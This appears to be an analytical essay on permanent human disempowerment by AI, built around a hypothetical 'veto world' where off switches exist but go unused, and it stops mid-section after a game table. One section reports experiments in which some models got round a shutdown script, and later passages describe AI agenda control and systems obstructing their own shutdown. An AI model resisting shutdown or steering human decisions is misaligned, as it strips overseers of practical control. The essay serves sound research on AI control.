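# Lock-in and the Permanent Loss of Human Control

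## Formal rights, practical control and the question of permanence

Permanent human disempowerment is a possible outcome of advanced artificial intelligence in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose the ability to steer civilisation and never regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists it with human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation as one of three extreme endpoints of AI risk. It is the hardest of the three to recognise because there may be no visible breakdown. People might still own the companies, elect the governments and command the armies without their decisions making any difference.

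Judging such a case requires distinguishing formal control rights from practical control. A formal control right is a legal, contractual or technical entitlement to direct, change or stop a system or institution. Practical control is the ability to use such rights to change an outcome, with consequences the holder could bear. Here, disempowerment means humanity's loss of practical control over the direction of civilisation, regardless of what formal rights remain.

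### The veto world

In a hypothetical world, AI systems run nearly every firm, ministry and army. They plan, buy, negotiate and draft regulations well enough that the shops are full and pensions arrive on time. Each organisation has a human principal, a person or body that the AI system acts for and that has the right to stop it. A shipping company's principal is its board, a pensions ministry's is the minister, and an army's is the head of government. Every system would obey an order to stop and would do nothing to prevent one.

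In the veto world, the principals have had the right to switch off their AI systems for decades, but none of them has used it. A shipping company that switched off its AI would miss deliveries within a day and lose its customers to rivals within weeks. A ministry that did so would stop paying pensions, and an army would be vulnerable to a neighbour whose own systems were still running.

The case assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Without AGI, the board could dismiss the system and hire people who did at least some of the work better. But replacing an AGI with people would risk leaving the company slower or more expensive than its rivals.

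It also assumes that engineers have made good progress on alignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) defines alignment as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want" and applies the word to economies and states as well as to AI systems. Each AI system in the veto world is aligned with its principal, at least to the extent that it stops when told. But the economy and the states that these systems make up may still not be aligned with people. The paper argues that a whole society can drift away from human interests while every AI system in it follows its local instructions.

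In the veto world, the law names a responsible person for every system, and the off switches work. A constitutional lawyer might well conclude that humans were in control, since people have always delegated, as passengers do to pilots and shareholders to managers. An economist might ask what happens to a principal who uses the veto, learn that the organisation fails, and conclude that nobody was in control of anything that mattered.

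The two visitors disagree partly about what people are supposed to control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that most writing on the subject asks whether people can constrain the AI. By that standard the veto world is a success. They prefer to ask whether people can choose an aim that is plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then reliably achieve it. The shipping board can halt its ships, but it cannot run the company at a human pace and stay in business. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. This partly reconciles the visitors, since the lawyer is right about one board's control of its ships and the economist may be right about humanity's control of its economy.

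Chin and colleagues count people as controlling a goal only if the goal is not a foregone conclusion. Humanity wants the sun to rise, and it does, but they do not count this as control because it would happen whatever anyone did. If food and pensions would likewise keep arriving in the veto world whatever any human decided, then the comfort of that world is no evidence of control either. A defender of that world could fairly answer that people gave the AI systems these tasks in the first place, but this answer holds only as long as people could still give them different tasks.

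Chin and colleagues also mention the objection that people never had control and so cannot lose it. The objection has some force, because in a liberal democracy today, a majority of citizens who wanted one company to switch off one data centre could not be sure of making it happen, and certainly not quickly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that until now even dictatorships have needed human workers, officials and soldiers, any of whom could refuse, and that this dependence gave people power over institutions whether or not a constitution granted it. In the veto world, institutions no longer depend on people in this way. This answer to the objection seems right, but it makes disempowerment a matter of degree, so anyone who claims that humanity has lost control should say how much, and compared with what period.

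*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust in the systems, and active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. The veto world, in which no AI system rebels, is a pure case of passive loss. The same paper describes a scheme, proposed by Stix and colleagues in 2025, for grading such losses by severity (how many people they affect, and how much) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). The scheme calls a severe loss "bounded" if people can readily interrupt it and "strict" if they cannot. The loss in the veto world looks severe on any reading, but how hard it would be to interrupt is an open question.

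### How the ideas came together

The terms for judging such a world developed over about twenty years. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which put permanent stagnation and permanent tyranny in the same class as extinction. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) presented existential risk to general readers as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and described the loss of that potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examined lock-in itself, the fixing of an important feature of the future. It argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values, and to build institutions that pursued them, for millions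 of years or longer. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence that builds up as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, with no sudden takeover. A version of their paper appeared later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its abstract moves in one sentence from an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence to permanent disempowerment and then to existential catastrophe, though each step needs its own argument.

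### The five questions

Taken apart, a verdict on the veto world needs answers to five questions:

1. Do the formal rights still give practical control?
2. If they do not, why do they go unused?
3. Can people regain control?
4. Is the situation a lock-in?
5. Is it an existential catastrophe?

Whether a right gives practical control depends on what using it would change and how much damage it would do. The shipping company's board can use its right if a week's stoppage would cost 1 per cent of yearly revenue. If the stoppage would put the company out of business, the right gives the board little practical control, because using it would also end the board's own role.

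The next question is why a right goes unused, because disuse alone is poor evidence of the reason. One board may never stop its AI because it likes every decision, while another dislikes the decisions but fears that stopping the AI would bankrupt the company. The two boards behave the same way, but they would respond differently if circumstances changed. The second might stop its AI if its rivals agreed to stop theirs on the same day.

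Then there is recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki use two separate quantities here. The first, *H*<sub>agency</sub>(*t*), runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence people have at time *t*. The second is a probability:

*Q*<sub>agency</sub> = *P*(no permanent loss of human agency | *F*)

where *F* is some specified hazardous process involving AI, such as the handing over of institutions that produced the veto world. Neither quantity comes with a measuring procedure, and Sienicki and Sienicki are open about that. The separation is useful all the same. The description of the veto world suggests a low *H* and leaves *Q* undetermined, since two worlds that look identical on a given day can differ in whether anyone could ever change them. Even a low *Q* would be only a forecast of permanent loss.

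Not every author separates the loss of control from its permanence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines gradual disempowerment as a permanent loss of human agency. It describes a world much like this one, an equilibrium in which people retain votes and formal authority while actual power has moved to optimisation processes indifferent to them. But whether such a loss is permanent needs evidence and should not be settled by definition. Here, gradual disempowerment refers only to how control is lost, and permanent disempowerment means that no realistic route back remains for the rest of humanity's future.

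Lock-in is a separate question from recovery because it can apply to any important feature of the future, not only human control. Some authors use the word to mean that nobody can change the feature, and others to mean that it will very probably not change. The veto world is locked in only in the second sense, because its principals could all give the order tomorrow but almost certainly will not.

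The last question, about catastrophe, involves value judgements. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The veto world as described is a case of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues regard even that as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose. Sienicki and Sienicki are more guarded, pointing out that calling such a loss existential involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

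Some definitions of existential catastrophe also rely on expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If a civilisation has an even chance of a future worth 100 or a future worth 0, the expected value of its future is 50. An event that cuts the chance of the good future from one half to one tenth lowers the expected value to 10, although nobody has yet lost anything. Under such a definition, the arrival of the veto world could be a catastrophe even if a way out still existed, provided it was unlikely enough. Sienicki and Sienicki would resist that conclusion because they hold that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish that a loss is irreversible.

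### How the answers come apart

The five questions need separate answers, because a "no" to the first does not necessarily lead to catastrophe, as three cases show.

Suppose that in the veto world's thirtieth year, governments sign a treaty under which all shipping companies slow down together. No company now loses customers by stopping, so boards begin to use their rights, and other industries follow. People's loss of control was real but reversible. Bostrom similarly classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as "endurable" for humanity because humanity could eventually recover, though he granted that it would be extremely horrible and that many individuals and persecuted groups would never recover. The thirty years in the veto world are likewise a whole working life for the people who live through them.

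A lock-in can also be good. Suppose people build a ban on slavery into every AI-run court and police force so that no later government can lift it, but still decide everything else for themselves. This would permanently fix an important feature of the future, yet few would call it disempowerment, and fewer still a catastrophe. Ord's phrase leaves room for this, since he warns specifically against getting locked into bad futures. But the example is comfortable only because the ban is right, and a generation that locked in a mistaken rule the same way would probably feel just as sure of it.

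Finally, an existential catastrophe can happen while humans remain in control throughout. Ord gives the example of the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships were using depth charges to try to force it to the surface. The captain was out of radio contact and unsure whether war had begun. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On the other three submarines in the group, the consent of those two officers would have been enough to fire. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the captain also needed, and Arkhipov refused. Ord grants that nobody knows precisely what would have happened if Arkhipov had agreed, since the captain might still have held back. But he thinks a nuclear strike on the American ships would most likely have led to nuclear retaliation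 and then to full-scale nuclear war. If civilisation had then collapsed beyond recovery, humans would still have made every decision that led to the collapse.

Bostrom describes a slower version, in which a world government uses surveillance to make itself immune to insurrection and permanently halts technological progress. Humans would govern that world, but most people would have no say in it, so whether humans are in control again depends on which humans one means.

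Arkhipov's refusal was also a veto that worked. He withheld his consent, the crew did not fire the torpedo, and the submarine surfaced among the American ships to await orders from Moscow. The shipping board in the veto world has the right to refuse too, but refusing would destroy its company.

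## Checking whether formal rights still give practical control

The shipping board's problem is older than AI. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its examples, superiors could refuse but mostly do not: shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

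### How a subordinate gains real authority

Aghion and Tirole explain the gap by who knows what. In their model, a principal hires an agent to find and carry out a project. The candidate projects look alike to anyone who has not investigated them, and for each party at least one would be very harmful. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. An uninformed one dares not pick at random, so she approves whatever an informed agent recommends. He recommends his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests fit hers. Before the cost of her own research, she can therefore expect

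*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

The agent has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose the shipping board understands 5 per cent of its decisions and its AI understands 95 per cent, with *B* at 100 and α at 0.8. The AI then has real authority over about 90 per cent of decisions. The board can expect an average of about 77 per decision, compared with 5 if it ignored the AI's advice. It therefore has good reason to approve nearly everything the AI recommends, and does so without being deceived or threatened.

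The model also implies that a better adviser gets less scrutiny. The principal gains (1 − *e*α)*B* from being informed. With α at 0.8, the gain is 60 if the agent understands half the decisions and 24 if he understands 95 per cent. If he understands 99 per cent and α rises to 0.98, the gain is about 3. A board that had to spend 10 on understanding a decision would do so in the first two cases but not in the last. Progress on alignment can therefore improve a board's results while weakening its control over them. The principal in the model knows α, but a real board would have to estimate it from the AI's record and might not notice when α fell if it had stopped investigating.

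Several other factors make principals more likely to approve. A principal with many subordinates has little time for each. The sooner a decision loses its value, the less she investigates before approving. When several owners share the gains from supervision, each may leave the checking to the others. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run organisation deliberately overloads the principal, because subordinates try harder when they expect less interference.

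A right to refuse can still help a principal who knows very little. If the agent can prove facts about a project, the principal can withhold approval until the agent proves that it is not the harmful one. A shipping board could demand proof that a new route plan breaks no safety law, although it would need some way to check the proof. A low number of refusals does not establish who is in charge. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may never propose projects they expect to be rejected. If the AI drops plans that the board would reject, the board has influence that does not appear in any record of refusals.

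### What a right-holder needs

In the basic model, an informed principal can overrule her agent for free. The boards and ministers of the veto world have no such luck, and need at least five things:

1. Knowledge of the options, including any that the AI system has not proposed.
2. A means of stopping that works on the whole activity.
3. A cost of stopping that they can bear.
4. A substitute for any essential work that stops.
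5. Other people's cooperation, where acting alone would achieve little.

An off switch can work on one machine without stopping the activity it was meant to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that copies of a system may be running in different data centres and countries, and that other systems may already have acted on its outputs. They list six things that affect people's capacity to intervene: whether they can locate the process, observe what it does, find someone with the authority to act, and isolate the relevant parts; how much important functions depend on the system; and whether an independent fallback exists. They give no formula for combining the six. The fallback also needs to be free of the original system's faults, since a second copy of a faulty AI would keep operations running but reproduce the fault.

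Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who lets an agent start projects without asking but can reverse them later at a cost, much as a legislature can remove a president by impeachment. Suppose reversing a decision costs 30, and the gain from reversing it is 20 in minor matters and 100 in major ones. The principal will reasonably let the minor decisions stand and reverse the major ones. If the organisation comes to depend on the agent so heavily that reversal costs 120, she will never intervene, even though her formal right to do so is unchanged.

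A right to switch machines off can be harder to use when nothing can replace them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access to the machines but have no acceptable way to continue essential services once they are off. A ministry that trains staff to pay pensions by hand, and rehearses the switch every year, has more practical control than one with the same legal powers but no such staff.

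Chin and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which control requires four things: the ability to keep setting and changing goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the main one. A veto provides only a small part of this. For example, a board may be able to halt its fleet but not get the company to pursue a different aim.

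### Whether AI systems would resist shutdown

The veto world assumes that the off switches work. But many researchers argue that capable AI systems would resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that their arguments need much more support than they have. He focuses on what he calls the catastrophic shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, does not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

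The best-known argument that AI agents will resist being switched off is instrumental convergence, which holds that staying on helps with almost any goal, so agents with almost any goal will try to stay on. Thorstad answers that an agent can have several goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on. Many goals would also suffer in an existential catastrophe. Turner and co-authors gave a mathematical version of the argument in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three objections to it, one of which is that we can infer little about how an agent with particular values will behave from what would happen under most possible sets of values.

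Experiments provide more direct evidence. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told the models to comply, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4, which fell to 2 per cent when the instructions put shutdown above everything else. Thorstad, who examines the study closely, observes that the task had no serious stakes and that most of the trouble came from one model out of thirteen. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

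Thorstad also discusses two theorems. Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its off button. One assumption is that the agent does not mind interfering with the button as such. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system could likewise prefer to continue and still stop on request, because it takes the request as a sign of danger or cares about doing what people ask. The other theorem, by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that would have performed best in training. For each such function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, they can construct others that do not. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible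 because it implies that a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino ones.

These replies apply better to emergencies than to the veto world. An AI system that runs a pensions ministry could foresee that shutdown would leave pensioners without money, so a request to stop would be weaker evidence that continuing was dangerous. Whether it complied would then depend mostly on its respect for the minister's wishes. Thorstad also shows only gaps in the arguments that shutdown is difficult, which does not prove that shutdown is easy.

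Thorstad adds that designing an AI to accept shutdown reduces its performance. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they would gain nothing by resisting shutdown. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten. An agent that picks each length half the time collects 5.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent picks the long run and collects ten. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax. A company that accepted it could shut its AI down more reliably, but the AI would be less productive.

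### Acting alone and acting together

Whether an organisation can afford to stop using an AI often depends on whether others stop too. Imagine ten shipping companies, each of which could survive losing at most 10 per cent of its yearly revenue. A company that stops its AI alone loses 40 per cent, because its customers leave. If all ten stop at once, each loses only 4 per cent, because the customers have nowhere else to go. So the companies have practical control only if they act together. If ports and warehouses had come to rely on the same systems, a joint stop might cost each company 60 per cent, and even the ten together would lack practical control, although their formal rights would be the same.

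In theory, the companies could always all act at once, but joint control means little unless they also have a way to propose a stop, agree on it and check that the others have kept their word. With such a process they would be able to stop together, though competition and mistrust might still keep them from doing so.

Humanity's practical control over its civilisation is mostly of this joint kind, since hardly any individual has ever been able to change its direction. Surveying principals individually could therefore fail to detect this control. Every principal in the veto world might truthfully answer "no" to "could you stop your system?" even though all of them could do it together.

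### Decisive coalitions

A group can also lose control of its decisions while its members go on voting. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, studies this with social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. It analyses decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. In the standard definition (*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, 2021), a coalition is decisive for option *x* over option *y* if the whole group ranks *x* above *y* whenever all the coalition's members do. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being decisive.

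Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. Disenfranchisement removes people from decision-making roles, enfranchisement of AI gives AI systems a share in the decision, and agenda control involves AI systems influencing which options reach the people who decide.

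A five-seat committee under majority rule is a convenient test case. Any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
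| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the three people can still decide without an AI vote if they all agree. With three AI seats, people can't pass or block a proposal on their own, and the AI systems can decide alone. Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members each, and every member belongs to six of them, so the change is visible only in which members of each coalition are people and which are AI systems.

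Each step in the table replaces a person with an AI system, so it combines disenfranchisement with enfranchisement. If the five people kept their seats and AI systems received extra ones, the people could outvote up to four AI systems by voting together. If the committee instead shrank from five people to one and no AI systems received votes, it would remain entirely human, but its minimal coalition would fall from three people to one. Someone who tracked only one of the measures could miss either change.

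Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. How much human control this preserves depends on where the minimum is set. On the committee, a rule that every decisive coalition must include at least one person would permit two AI seats, so two AI systems and one person could outvote the other two people. If that person could not judge the proposals, Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that he would tend to approve them, so his vote would satisfy the rule without adding much human control.

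An AI system can control a committee's agenda even when every member is human. Suppose an AI system without a vote examines six plans and shows the members two. They can choose freely between those two, but no coalition of members can secure any of the four they never saw. As Boudreaux put it in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), people would not even know about the excluded options.

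Controlling the order of votes is sometimes enough to control the outcome. Suppose a committee of five must choose between plans A, B and C. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the committee first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, it chooses C. Starting with B against C produces A, and starting with C against A produces B. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three plans, even though every member has seen them all and voted sincerely.

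The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux describes this as the AI systems being in control, but a human dictator would also fit the definition. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) examines rules under which a coalition wins exactly when it includes every member of one particular group. Such a rule is oligarchic whoever the members of that group are. Arrow's theorem, a central result in voting theory, derives a dictator from a few mild-looking conditions on how a group ranks three or more options, with no AI involved.

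At the other extreme, five people who must all agree before anything happens also have just one minimal coalition, made up of all five. The end state, a single minimal coalition, therefore covers both one-man rule and a group in which everyone has a veto. It does not by itself show who holds power or, without the coalition's size, how concentrated power is. The other two measures add this information, so they can distinguish a coalition of one AI system from a coalition of five people.

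The three measures don't account for what people would lose by making a decision. If an auditor applied them to the written rules of the veto world, the results would look excellent, because a human board is decisive for stopping each company's AI and no AI system has a vote. The auditor would also have to ask whether any coalition of people can turn the AI off and keep the company operating.

### Power as a range of reachable goals

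Another group of measures skips the rules and asks what a person can bring about. Turner and co-authors measure an agent's power in a given situation by how well it could do from there on average, across many different goals. They use this to study AI systems. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply a similar idea to people, in order to give AI systems the objective of preserving human power. For person *h* in situation *s*, they define power as

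*W*<sub>h</sub>(*s*) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> *V*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

where *V*<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *g*) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if she pursued it, and ζ is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight goals has log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits of power. A choice between two sure outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, which gives her half a chance at any of four outcomes, is worth nothing if ζ is 2.

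The probabilities account for what the person knows, how well she reasons and what other people are likely to do. An older measure called "empowerment" leaves these factors out and captures how strongly a person's actions can influence what happens next, without referring to goals. Under the newer measure, a legal right adds little to a person's score if she does not understand it or if it only works when unwilling rivals join in. In principle, that makes it a good way to measure practical control, but applying it to a real society would require a model of that society good enough to supply the probabilities.

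Heitzig and Potham then combine different people's scores in a way that penalises inequality. In one version of their formula, the AI system tries to minimise the sum of 1/*X* over all people, where *X* is the effective number of goals each can reach. Four people with four goals each have 8 bits between them and a sum of 1. If one person has 32 goals and the others have two each, they still have 8 bits between them, but the sum rises to about 1.5, which counts as worse. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which uses the same framework, builds its total in stages, from single goals to one person's power, then to everyone's power at one moment, and finally to everyone's power over the long term.

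These measures leave out how much each goal matters. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid such judgements because they do not want an AI system to guess what people really want. But a citizen of the veto world who could choose among a million holidays would have about 20 bits of power from holidays alone, even with no say in what the economy was for.

### Whose control, and over what

Definitions of disempowerment differ in what people must have lost. A very strict definition would count humanity as disempowered only once it had no meaningful influence over the state and direction of civilisation. The veto world might not qualify, because its principals could still change its direction if they all stopped their systems, though the consequences would be terrible. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". By that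 standard, whether the veto world qualifies depends on whether a board meaningfully commands its company's ships when the only order it can add is to stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki look at influence over civilisation's long-term course. They require that people be able, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but not that people supervise every action. The veto world fails this test if its principals have no bearable way to revise anything.

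*Human empowerment in an AI society* uses a much wider notion of disempowerment, which covers any loss of causal influence by humans or by values they endorse. It includes individuals losing agency, people imposing their will on others, and culture drifting away from its human origins. This draws attention to harms that a focus on humanity as a whole would miss. It is less useful as a test for the veto world, because most of recorded history would fail it too.

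Chin and colleagues report the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between AI systems dominating people by exercising power over them, incapacitating them by undermining their ability to get what they want, and disenfranchising them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. (Moon and Boudreaux use "disenfranchisement" more narrowly, for the removal of people from decisions.) The veto world involves no obvious domination and perhaps little incapacitation, but it is a clear case of disenfranchisement in Bales's sense.

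All these definitions leave room for disagreement about who counts as "people". Suppose the veto world has 8 billion inhabitants, and 200 of them regain working control over all its AI systems through a treaty. If control by some humans is enough, humanity is back in control. A majoritarian would say it is not, unless the other inhabitants can instruct or replace the 200. If everyone must have a share, even an ordinary democracy with a powerless minority falls short. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their scale of human agency does not settle how influence is distributed. It seems clearest to report both that control has returned to human hands and that nearly everyone still lacks it, since a single verdict would leave out one of these findings.

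People may also want control over different things. A human territory might make its own laws, run its own schools and have plenty of land and energy, while AI systems direct a far larger civilisation outside it. Its inhabitants would govern their own affairs as fully as most nations ever have. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard they would still be disempowered, because they would not control the long-term course of civilisation as a whole. Many people might accept that arrangement. But if the territory's self-government lasted only as long as the AI systems outside chose to respect the border, it would be fragile, and the inhabitants would lack practical control over their own future as well.

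### Whether people had control to begin with

A critic can object to all these tests that people never had control. The critic can point to the voters who cannot get one data centre switched off, to companies that sometimes ignore the law, and to the outsized influence that wealth gave a few people long before AI. Chin and colleagues also say that situations in which people can lose control, as they define it, have existed for a long time. The critic may therefore reasonably ask what control AI would take away.

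Most of the obstacles voters face are rules they can change. Property rights and court procedures protect the owner of the data centre this month, but over several years a determined majority can elect a new legislature, amend the law and close the building. Although this is slow and uncertain, it is still practical control, and the delays exist partly to protect people from hasty majorities. A legislature in the veto world could pass the same law, but no human workforce could take over the machines' work, so the country might be unable to cope with the closure.

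Kulveit and colleagues give a deeper reply, that institutions have always had to take account of people because institutions depend on them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent. The influence this dependence gives people is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it. Today's voter who cannot close a data centre still has that influence, unlike the voter in the veto world.

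That reply works best against the claim that nothing would change. It does not show that the change would be sudden or that AI would be its only cause, and one could fairly see the loss as part of an older trend towards concentrated wealth and power. One can measure the loss by comparing how often people achieve the same goal before and after the change. If citizens who wanted a dangerous factory closed within five years used to succeed 40 per cent of the time and now succeed 2 per cent of the time, they have lost most of their control over such factories, although they never had full control.

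## Finding out why control rights go unused

A shareholder who never votes may be happy with the company, may think her vote is too small to matter, or may not know she has one. The company's records look the same in each case. But a happy shareholder needs no help, while the others might vote if someone organised them or told them about their rights.

The contented and the frightened boards of the veto world differ in the same way. An outsider who forced the contented boards to take back control would override their choice, but respecting the frightened boards' inaction would leave them in an arrangement that none of them wants. A board's reason for inaction can also change over time. It may start out content but no longer have a choice once the last staff who could replace the system have retired.

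### How people come to depend on AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a whole society could reach this point without anyone intending it. In the economy, competition pushes companies to replace their staff with cheaper AI, because those that do can undercut those that don't. Competition also favors replacing managers and investors once AI systems make better decisions than they do. People lose wages first, and then their say in what companies produce and where capital goes.

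The state would also depend less on its people, which would weaken their influence over it. Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and 30 per cent from taxes on company profits. A strike that halved the country's wages would cost it 35 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on the profits of AI-run companies later supplied 90 per cent of revenue, the same strike would cost it 5 per cent. The government would have less reason to listen to strikers, and automated security forces would not refuse to disperse them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil and depend less on their citizens' work. The comparison shows only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

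Culture has also depended on people, who wrote songs, news and sermons and passed them on. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced most of this material, and people also discussed it with AI companions, ideas could spread because they held attention or suited the organisations paying for them, even if they harmed the people who adopted them.

The three processes reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich through automation can spend more on lobbying and advertising, which brings laws and attitudes that favour further automation. A government that wanted to protect human jobs would be acting against the companies that fund it, and would need support from voters who get their news from those companies' systems.

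In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz stresses that this account does not require AI systems to revolt or collude. Owners give the systems more freedom because close supervision slows them down, and owners who refuse lose out to their competitors.

### Eight routes to an unused veto

These pressures explain why people would hand tasks over to AI. It is less obvious why people would never take those tasks back if every system still stopped when told to. This could happen in at least eight ways.

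The simplest explanation is that stopping AI could be catastrophic once hospitals, farms and power grids all depend on it. Any backup from an earlier period may be too simple to run a world that has since become more complicated. People who profit from the dependence on AI may also lobby against building better backups.

Competition can remove the boards that use their vetoes without changing any board's mind. Suppose half of an industry's companies occasionally stop their AI for human review and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the other half never stop and grow by 8 per cent. After thirty years, the cautious half's share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent. An observer who saw vetoes becoming rarer might conclude that boards had come to trust AI more, even though every surviving board had behaved the same way throughout.

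Even if the companies all prefer to stop together, they might also fail to coordinate, because each hopes to take the others' customers or because they cannot agree on terms. AI systems would probably conduct the negotiations, so the outcome could depend on how much risk their makers had trained them to accept. Anyone who benefited from the existing arrangement would have a reason to sabotage the talks.

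Principals may also give up their rights voluntarily. Some may love their AI systems, believe it would be wrong to switch them off, or see them as worthy successors to humanity. Others may do it out of caution. Suppose each member of a board of five has a switch that can stop the AI, and each switch has a 2 per cent chance each year of being used wrongly because of panic, trickery or a stolen password. The chance of at least one wrongful stop is nearly 10 per cent in a year and about 64 per cent over ten years, so removing the switches could look like ordinary good management.

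The law can have the same effect. A legislature might grant AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, or the right to own property, vote or hold office. A later legislature could in principle repeal these rights, unless the constitution forbade it or AI voters blocked it. But if developers had built systems without off switches to comply with the law, repealing it would not give those systems off switches.

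Cultural change could lead people to stop wanting control. AI systems that avoid shutdown have longer to contribute to the culture, so it might slowly come to favour the view that shutting them down is wrong. If AI systems can also pick up values from that culture, the AI advisers that principals consult might come to share this view.

Power may also become concentrated in very few people. If a dictator's police and army consist of obedient AI, only the dictator has a veto, and it works perfectly. The off switches go unused because the dictator, who alone can use them, is satisfied with the way things are.

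Finally, misaligned systems may appear later, and a veto that went unused at first may then stop working. A method that makes the first AGIs obey stop orders might fail on more capable successors. If it has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on each new system, the chance that it fails on at least one of fifty is about 40 per cent. Competition could also favour systems that obstruct their own shutdown, even if nobody designed them to.

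These routes often combine. A board might give up its off switch because its AI adviser recommended doing so. The board and the adviser might both have been persuaded by a culture largely made by AI, and companies with off switches might already have been losing money in their industry.

### Two organisations and two remedies

Competition and mistrust can each leave a veto unused, but they call for different remedies. To illustrate this with a small game, suppose two organisations each choose whether to restore human control or leave AI in charge. The table shows what one of them gets for each combination of choices.

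| Its own choice | The other restores human control | The other leaves AI in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Restore human control | 3 | 0 |
| Leave AI in charge | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Each organisation gets 3 if both restore human control and 1 if neither does, so both would gain by restoring it together. Whether they can do so depends on what an organisation gets by leaving its AI in charge while the other slows down.

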